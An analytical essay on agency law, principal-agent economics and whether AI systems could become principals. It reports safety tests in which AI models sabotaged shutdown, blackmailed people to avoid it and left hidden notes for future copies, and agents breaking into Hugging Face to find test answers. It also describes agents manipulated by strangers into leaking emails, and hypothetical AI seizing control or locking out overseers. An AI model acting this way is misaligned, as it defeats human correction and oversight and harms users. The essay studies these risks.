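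A digital signature can show who sent a report and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the report is true. Suppose the consultant notices 80% of the program's serious mistakes, and each tier passes bad news upwards 90% of the time. The news has to go from the consultant to the chief engineer, then to the works department, and then to the mayor, so she hears of 58% of the mistakes (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). With only one tier between her and the program, she would hear of 72%. Both figures are too high if reporting a mistake makes the tier above look careless.

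Tomašev and colleagues also propose dividing each task until somebody can check every piece. This works for computer code that has to pass a test, but it works less well for a holiday, because the flights and the hotel can each meet their specifications even if the hotel is in a different city from the one the flights go to. Somebody has to check the whole plan, which is work the customer wanted to avoid by delegating.

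Instructions can also come from outside the delegation chain. A language model receives messages from its supervisor and from strangers alike as text. Cheong and colleagues describe tests in which an AI agent disclosed 124 emails, some with bank details and medical records, after someone who wasn't its owner claimed the matter was urgent. In another test, someone gained administrator access just by using a false display name. People can usually tell their boss from a stranger, so models of delegation rarely account for an agent that doesn't know who its principal is.

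### Who can be a principal in law

American agency law requires a person on both sides. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which courts widely treat as authoritative, counts as persons human beings, governments and any organisation that can hold rights and owe duties. Powell quotes the comment that deals with software, comment e to section 1.04: a computer program "is not capable of acting as a principal or an agent". The *Restatement* classes programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", alongside animals and objects. (One of the cases it cites treats dogs as a dangerous weapon in an armed robbery.)

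Kleinberger (2011) likewise writes in the legal textbook *Agency, Partnerships, and LLCs* that a program can't be an agent "even when serving an intermediary function". Under this law, a customer whose AI assistant hires a courier has therefore hired the courier directly, using the assistant as a tool.

Desai and Riedl add that software can't consent to act for someone, as an agent must, but that depends on what counts as consent. Kleinberger explains that legal consent depends on outward behaviour, not private thoughts. An estate agent who receives a letter asking him to sell a house can accept by putting up a "For Sale" sign. A program that replies "Sure" and starts work behaves in much the same way. The requirement that an agent be a person is therefore harder for software to meet, though Powell notes that the *Restatement*'s view of programs applies only "at present".

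Treating a program as a tool can leave its user worse off than treating it as an agent would. Desai and Riedl imagine a boss who tells an assistant to get an urgent document to another city by the next morning. The assistant pays $150 for a courier when others would have charged $100 or $75. The boss gave no instructions about price, so the choice was probably within the assistant's implied authority and the boss has to pay. If the assistant had hired a private jet, the boss could have argued that no reasonable assistant would have thought this was allowed. That argument is harder to make about a program treated as a tool, because a tool has no authority to exceed.

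In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could get a discount. When he took Air Canada to a tribunal in British Columbia, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument. Desai and Riedl oppose treating software as a person because they think it would make such excuses easier.

### Agency law as a guide

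Many legal scholars still find agency law useful, even though it doesn't apply to programs directly. Kolt uses it to identify problems, but doubts that the usual solutions of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will do much to govern systems that act at great speed and scale and make decisions nobody can interpret. He argues for new technical and legal infrastructure.

Desai and Riedl also use agency law "only by analogy", as a list of harms to avoid, but they are more confident that engineers can avoid them. For example, an assistant can't buy blueberries online unless the shop's software accepts the order, so shops can limit what it does. They also want developers to train systems to put the user's interests first, as the duty of loyalty requires of a human agent. Relying on the shop's software to limit the assistant works well for ordinary shopping, but this kind of safeguard offers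 less protection against a system that acts without the other side's permission, as Hugging Face found in July 2026.

Cheong and colleagues argue that the two-party model doesn't fit AI systems. The law can divide even a long chain of human agents into pairs of one principal and one agent. An AI system can't be divided this way, because several companies have already shaped its behaviour before the user types anything. Cheong and colleagues conclude that the principal is indeterminate. A human agent may serve several principals only if they all give informed consent, but an AI system's users usually can't see the other parties' instructions.

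Kleinberger's partial answer is that lawyers should ask whether someone is an agent for the purposes of a particular consequence, rather than whether they are an agent in general. In *Great Expectations*, the lawyer Jaggers brings Pip money from an unnamed benefactor but refuses to carry back Pip's thanks. He is the benefactor's agent for delivering money but not for receiving messages. Similarly, the customer might be liable for the courier's $20 claim, while the developer might be liable for a claim about a dangerous fault in the model.

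Narrower questions make it easier to decide who should pay, but answering them doesn't settle what the assistant should do when the customer wants the cheapest hotel and the travel company wants to sell her a different one. Cheong and colleagues think legislators may have to divide the duties among the companies involved. Their example is the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, an American law that they credit with coordinating the responsibilities of advisers, brokers and the firms that hold clients' assets.

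An AI system might also control a legal principal without becoming a legal person itself. Powell describes a proposal by the law professor Shawn Bayern to put an AI system in control of a limited liability company that has no human members. The company would be a legal person, so it could hire people. State legislatures could prevent this by changing their company laws. If they didn't, a courier who worked for such a company could sue the company, his principal, but his work might not serve any human being's ends.

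## Whether an AI system could be a principal in its own right

A company that an AI system ran without human members would exist only because a legislature allowed it. A bolder claim is that a sufficiently capable system could become a principal whatever the law said. The property-rights theory of the firm suggests an argument for this claim:

1. Whoever holds residual control is the principal.
2. When contracts fail, residual control settles everything.
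3. A sufficiently capable AI system would hold residual control.
4. So the AI system would be the principal.

The AI system would be an ultimate principal, because it would delegate for its own ends and answer to nobody. But the argument works only if "residual control" means the same thing throughout. In the printing press example it meant a right that a court would uphold, while in the claim about a capable AI system it means power. Grossman and Hart partly support treating the right and the power as the same, since they "virtually define ownership as the power to exercise control". They add that an owner has every right he hasn't given away, unless a government or someone else has taken it by force.

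### Buying the firm

Grossman and Hart wanted to explain, among other things, why one giant company doesn't own everything. Suppose a car maker buys the firm that supplies its seats. It keeps the same manager, pays him the seat firm's whole profit and goes on buying seats at the old price. The only change is that the car maker can now step in when that would help. So it seems that buying a supplier could never do harm.

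They answer that the car maker can't promise to step in only when it would help. Residual rights are the powers that nobody could describe in advance, so no contract can limit how their owner uses them. The manager expects interference and so puts less work into building up the seat firm. A company should therefore buy a supplier only if control improves its own management by more than it harms the supplier's.

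This theory classifies working relationships by who controls the assets, regardless of job titles. An insurance company may sell through employees or independent agents, and it can pay both by commission. The important difference is that an independent agent owns his client list. Similarly, many eighteenth-century shoemakers stopped sewing at home and began to use a factory owner's machines. Even if they earned the same amount per shoe, Grossman and Hart would call the factory a more integrated firm because it owned more of the equipment. By the same reasoning, whether an AI system has residual control depends on who controls the computers, electricity and bank accounts it uses.

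An agent can also become the owner. Suppose the business owner sells her business to the salesperson for 70, which he has saved. If he makes the effort, he expects 80 from the client at a cost of 10, so he breaks even. She receives exactly what a perfectly faithful salesperson would have earned her. The sale eliminates the agency cost because he now works for himself and is no longer her agent. She therefore has no say in what he does with the business, even if he turns it into a different kind of business.

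Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the idea of "selling the firm to the agent" to Facebook's news feed. An algorithm rewarded for clicks may drive users away in the long run. "Selling" Facebook to the algorithm would mean rewarding it for everything that users, advertisers and others value about the network. This would change the algorithm's goal, but the company would keep control because it would still own the servers and could rewrite the algorithm. An algorithm that literally owned Facebook could decide Facebook's purpose. If it had taken control by force, the previous owners would not have received the equivalent of the 70.

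Owning assets doesn't make someone a principal, because a principal needs another party to carry out a task. The salesperson who has bought the business has all the residual control, but he has no agent until he hires someone. Ownership isn't necessary either, since a patient is her doctor's principal even though the doctor owns the clinic.

### Work under threat

A powerful AI system might force people to carry out its tasks. They would not be its agents under the common law, because they would not have consented. Economic models don't always require consent. *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) points out that for most of history most employers relied on force or the threat of it, and models slavery and serfdom as principal-agent relationships.

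Unlike the business owner, the employer in their model can punish a worker who fails and harm one who refuses the job. They call his means of harming those who refuse "guns", a term that also covers guards, confiscated identity papers and courts that favour employers. A worker who refuses suffers this harm before she escapes to whatever alternative she had. The participation constraint therefore still applies, but the employer can make it easier to satisfy.

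In the sales example, the salesperson will make an effort only if success leaves him at least 25 better off than failure. The owner originally created the whole gap with a bonus. If she could also punish him, she could pay him 15 for success and impose a punishment as bad as losing 10 for failure, and he would be just willing to take the job. If she could also threaten anyone who refused the job with harm as bad as losing 15, she wouldn't have to pay him at all. Suppose the guards who make the threat believable cost her 6.

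| What the owner can use | Pay for success | Punishment for failure | Owner's gain | Salesperson's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 25 | 0 | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Pay and punishment | 15 | 10 | 68 | 0 | 68 |
| Pay, punishment and threats against refusal | 0 | 25 | 74 | −15 | 59 |

In the last row, the salesperson loses 10 from the effort and another 5 from the one-in-five chance of punishment. He would also lose 15 by refusing, so he takes the job. The guards make the owner 6 better off and the salesperson 15 worse off. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that in their model coercion always makes workers try harder and always reduces the two sides' combined welfare.

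They also find that employers use more coercion against people with worse alternatives, even though such people need less persuading to stay. These workers end up working harder and so succeed more often. Because the employer has to pay for success, threats that lower the wage save him more. More productive employers coerce more for the same reason, which leaves their workers worse off. If this carried over to AI, a highly productive system would be especially coercive toward the people working for it and leave them worse off.

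Chwe (1990), in *Why Were Workers Whipped?*, had already argued that employers inflict pain on people with bad alternatives, and used this to explain why employers beat children and not adults during the industrial revolution. In Chwe's model, the employer can punish workers but can't make their alternatives worse, as in the middle row of the table, so workers never expect to do worse than they would elsewhere.

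A principal can therefore exist without the agent's free consent. Unless the agent happens to share its aims, the principal still needs something that the agent wants or fears, and has to make it depend on the agent's work. A salesperson who expects a beating whether or not the client signs has no reason to try. Acemoglu and Wolitzky assume that the employer keeps to his offer. Without courts to enforce its offers, an AI system would have to convince people that it would keep to them, just as people would have to convince AI systems that behaving well would save them from deletion.

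The system must also have a use for human work. Acemoglu and Wolitzky assume that a worker produces more for the coercive employer than she could elsewhere. They think this fits cases where the employer controls valuable land or capital. If a copy of an AI system could win the client just as reliably at a cost of 1, the system would have no reason to spend 6 on guards. And if the system could see everything people did, it could dictate how hard they worked, and the incentive problem would disappear. So the most powerful systems might be the least likely to have human agents, though they might still delegate to other AI systems.

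### Guardians, rulers and enemies

Grossman and Hart's model covers contracts that leave gaps, and it assumes that the two sides can bargain over those gaps at no cost and will keep to whatever they agree. It therefore doesn't show that residual control settles everything when contracts fail. If nobody can enforce anything, the bargain can fail, and so can the ownership behind it. The museum that lost its painting to a shipper nobody could stop still had the right to decide what happened to the painting, but it could not exercise that right.

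In that case, only a difference in power remains, and it could produce a principal-agent relationship or some other kind.

A guardian decides almost everything for a child, but for the child's benefit. If AI systems made all the important decisions and made them well, people would be in a position like the child's. People would not be the systems' agents, because they would not be acting on the systems' behalf, and they would hardly be principals, because they would set no terms. A child normally grows up, and until then a court can replace a bad guardian. People in the care of AI systems that no court could control would have neither protection, and the systems could turn against them, as some regents did when they deposed child kings.

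The nineteenth-century jurist John Austin described law as the commands of a sovereign who is able and willing to punish disobedience. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) considers this theory as a way of controlling AI systems, but the theory also suggests what it would mean for an AI system to rule. An AI ruler would be the principal of officials who carry out tasks for it, such as tax collectors, but not of people who only obey its laws, such as drivers who keep to the speed limit.

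Humans and AI systems might also be enemies. In Salib and Goldstein's game, each side either attacks or ignores the other, and neither works for the other. An AI system that seized human resources would control them, but that wouldn't make humans its agents, just as a burglary doesn't make the householder the burglar's agent.

| Relationship | Whose ends it serves | What people do | Is the AI system their principal? |
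|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian and ward | People's | Receive care | No |
| Ruler and subject | The system's, or a mixture | Obey rules, and sometimes carry out tasks | Only if they carry out its tasks |
| Employer and forced labourer | The system's | Carry out tasks | Yes |
| Enemies | Each side's own | Fight or keep away | No |

These differences affect which protections help people. A forced labourer would benefit from a place to escape to, but that would not help a ward who needs a court that can remove the guardian.

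### Sudden and gradual loss of control

The argument best fits the case in which an AI system seizes control, for example by copying itself to computers that its owner can't reach and then defending them. The owner would probably find out fairly soon, and an identifiable system would have taken control from her.

People might also lose control without anyone taking it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that ordinary incentives could gradually erode human influence over the main systems of society, even without a sudden leap in capability or openly hostile AI. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, AI systems would acquire real authority because they had the information, while people kept the formal authority. For example, a minister might still sign every decision her department made but no longer know enough to refuse one.

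*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one such path, in which companies widely adopt AI and replace their workers, who eventually can't afford what they need to survive. The paper stresses that this process has many participants and no single defining event. Much of the protection would therefore have to come after companies had built the technology, by managing how society adopts it and making sure people's needs are met.

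Hadfield and Koh summarise a model by the economists Ely and Szentes (2023) in which machines can produce either goods for people or more machines. Some "mutant" machines tend to multiply faster than one for one, and buyers can't perfectly tell them apart from machines that work properly, so prices no longer direct resources to where people want them. In every stable outcome, the mutants take over, all economic activity consists of machines making machines, and human consumption falls to zero.

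A small advantage is enough for something to spread in this way. Suppose one machine in a hundred is a mutant, and the number of mutants grows by 20% a year while the number of other machines stays the same. After 25 years about half the machines would be mutants, and after 50 years about 99%. (This leaves out the prices, which are the main subject of the model.)

It is hard to identify a principal in a world where people no longer benefit from production, because this could happen without any machine wanting anything or giving orders. The argument for AI as a principal depends on a single system holding residual control. After people gradually lose control, thousands of systems might each hold a small part of it, with no person or system able to direct the whole.

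The process might not run that far. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, notes that they assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose power. But progress could slow, because workers who lose their wages buy less, and companies with fewer customers have less to spend on better AI. This doesn't happen in Ely and Szentes's model, where the machines' output goes into more machines and doesn't depend on human customers. A real economy, however, would first have to get through a period when people still did most of the buying and could still vote.

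### Who writes the law

Control over the law would be worth more than control over any single asset, since the law determines who owns the assets. Kolt expects AI systems to use the law as well as be subject to it. A system doing market research for a start-up might buy data under a contract and have reason to sue if the data never arrived. Courts won't hear its case because it isn't a legal person, but it could ask a human to act for it. Several websites already let AI agents hire people.

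AI systems also help make law. In 2023 a Brazilian city government used AI to draft legislation, and the United Arab Emirates has indicated that it plans to do so nationally. Some American judges have used AI to research cases and draft opinions. Kolt worries that a system that influences the rules it must follow could write lenient ones, for example about online payments in cryptocurrency. If the same few models drafted the statutes and the judgments, any peculiarity in those models would appear in both.

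Civil servants draft many statutes but don't make the law, because a legislature can reject their drafts. This check depends on legislators understanding what they vote on. Kolt thinks AI systems might write rules faster than people could learn them, or reason about them in ways that people couldn't follow. He quotes a warning by Kulveit and colleagues that the legal system could become "not just complex but incomprehensible to humans". A legislature in that position would still have the formal authority to reject a draft, but it would have no good reason to do so.

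Kolt gives three reasons why punishments in Austin's sense might not restrain AI systems. Their developers may not want to build in penalties that would cost them money. People may become unable to disable or destroy a system that is more capable than they are. Even if they could, the threat might not deter the system, because its motives could be very unlike a human's or a company's.

Kolt considers an alternative from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (not the Hart of the property-rights theory). Hart thought that people in a working legal system treat the law as a standard for judging their own conduct, rather than obeying only to avoid punishment. Kolt calls it an open question whether anyone can build an AI system with that attitude. If someone could, the system might be too powerful for any court to punish and still accept the court's decisions, so its power would not make it an ultimate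 principal.

### What people might keep

The argument depends on the assumption that greater ability brings residual control. But people might keep control of the courts and the hardware, and keep legal ownership, even if AI systems surpassed them at every kind of work. Similarly, a company can shut a brilliant employee out of the office because the employee doesn't own it.

The way control is divided today gives this reply some support. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, study what happens when someone lets an AI agent use her account on a shopping site or social network. Agents and platforms change too much for a contract to cover every case in advance, so it matters who holds the right to decide whether the agent may log in. Zhang and Xu compare three arrangements:

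- The platform decides. It can protect its systems, but it can also lock the agent out after the user and the agent's provider have invested in setting it up. Since they expect this, they invest too little.
- The user decides. She and the provider then invest more, but some of the security and privacy risks fall on other people, so the provider spends too little on safety.
- The platform must admit agents that meet a certified standard, and may refuse the rest.

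They favour the certified standard in many cases. In all three arrangements, though, the AI agent has only the authority that the user lends it, and the user can take that authority back. The three parties in their model are the user, the platform and the company that provides the agent, and the agent itself has no rights to bargain over.

To gain residual control, an AI system would have to take it from many holders, including platforms, users, its developer, the owner of the data centre and the state. Some of these holders could stop the system even if the others failed. When OpenAI lost track of its agents in July 2026, it could still end the tests because the models apparently ran on its own computers.

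A right is of limited value, however, to people who would be badly harmed by using it. The owner of the coal mine could dismiss the only manager who knew how to run it, but would then have no coal. If hospitals and power grids depended on AI systems, people who owned every computer might still hesitate to turn the systems off. The value of their ownership depends on how well each side could manage without the other.

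### Bargaining with a stronger party

Suppose a human and an AI system can make an agreement worth 100 in total, and the human gets 10 if there is no agreement. They split the gain equally, meaning that each gets its outside option plus half of whatever is left. The human's share then depends on how well the system could do without her:

| AI system's outside option | Gain from agreeing | Human gets | AI system gets |
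|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 50 | 50 |
| 40 | 50 | 35 | 65 |
| 70 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 90 | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| 95 | None | 10 | 95 |

When the system's outside option rises from 10 to 70, the human's share falls from 50 to 20, although the total value of the agreement stays the same. Above 90, no voluntary agreement is possible, because after the human gets her 10, less is left than the system could get without an agreement. If people could switch the system off whenever talks failed, its outside option would be zero and the human would get 55.

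None of these rows makes the AI system a principal. At 70 it is a trading partner in a strong position, and the human can still refuse the deal. At 95 the two make no agreement. Hiring is one kind of agreement, but the size of each side's share doesn't determine who works for whom. A well-paid surgeon may gain more from an operation than the patient does, but the patient is still the principal.

Threats can produce an agreement where there would otherwise be none. Suppose the system's outside option is 95, and by threatening to punish refusal it can lower the human's from 10 to −20. Agreement is now worth 25 more to the two of them than refusal, and if they split that gain equally, she gets −7.5 and the system gets 107.5. She accepts, but she is 17.5 worse off than if the system had left her alone, while the system is only 12.5 better off. Their joint loss is 5, plus any resources the system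 uses to make the threat. If the agreement required her to work on the system's terms and for its ends, the system would be her principal in the way that an owner of serfs was theirs.

People partly control the outside options. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that designers who want to change a powerful system's goal may have to buy it out, much as one side of a contract pays the other to accept new terms. The old contract is the starting point for negotiation. A system whose expected payoff under its original goal is 70 will therefore have to be offered more than one whose expected payoff is 10, so designers who foresee this have a reason to choose the first goal carefully.

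People could also send a tougher negotiator. Hadfield and Koh recall the old finding that people can benefit from being represented by someone less desperate for a deal. AI makes this easier because designers can in principle choose how stubborn the negotiator is. But the other side can do the same. If two negotiators are dividing 100 and each refuses to accept less than 60, they won't agree, even if both sides would have been happy with 50.

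### Whether AI systems have ends of their own

An ultimate principal delegates in pursuit of its own ends, so an AI system can be one only if it has ends of its own. Economists look for ends in patterns of choice. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water should also prefer tea to water, and should prefer a high chance of tea to a low one. If all her choices are consistent in these ways, she behaves as though she gave each outcome a score and picked the option with the highest expected score.

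Hadfield and Koh cite Mazeika and colleagues (2025), among others, for evidence that language models make choices of this kind, including choices about risk and time. They also cite Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), who challenged the idea that models have stable preferences developers can steer. Hadfield and Koh think there is too little evidence to decide, and that findings about one generation of models may not hold for the next.

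The two sets of findings may be compatible. Suppose a model consistently ranks health above art when told it works for a hospital, but art above health in another conversation where it works for a museum. Its choices would be consistent within each conversation but not between them. Similarly, nobody would expect an actor who stays in character on stage to spend his own money as the character would. The consistency might also come from imitation, since the models learned from economics textbooks and records of how people choose.

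Some AI behaviour suggests aims that extend beyond a single conversation. Hadfield and Koh mention safety tests in which Claude, expecting to lose its memory, tried to leave hidden notes for future copies of itself. In other tests, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism, and Claude tended to blackmail people it believed were about to shut it down. But the coffee-fetching robot would also resist being switched off, even though its only goal is to finish the job someone gave it.

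The agents that broke into Hugging Face raise the same difficulty. They were persistent, but they were looking for the answers to a test that OpenAI had set. Priyanshu and colleagues found something closer to a preference that nobody had asked for, since many models steered wealthier users towards more expensive options. But a habit of recommending more expensive flights is very different from a goal that a system would hire people to pursue.

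An AI system wouldn't need perfectly consistent goals to be a principal, since people can be principals even though they change their minds and contradict themselves. Where the goals came from doesn't matter much either. A business owner may want to make money because her parents taught her to, and the goal is still hers. It matters more whether anyone with authority over the system can still change its goals.

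Suppose a company trains an AI system to run its warehouses at a profit, then goes bankrupt, and nobody switches the system off. It pays for its computers out of what it earns, and it hires couriers, sets their terms and stops using the slow ones. The couriers might work for it for years without knowing whether it pursued profit as its own end or only because the company had told it to. They would find out when a court appointed someone to take over the warehouses and she told the system to stop. If it stopped, it would have been an agent waiting for a new principal, but if it locked her out and went on hiring couriers, it would be hard to say whose agent it was.
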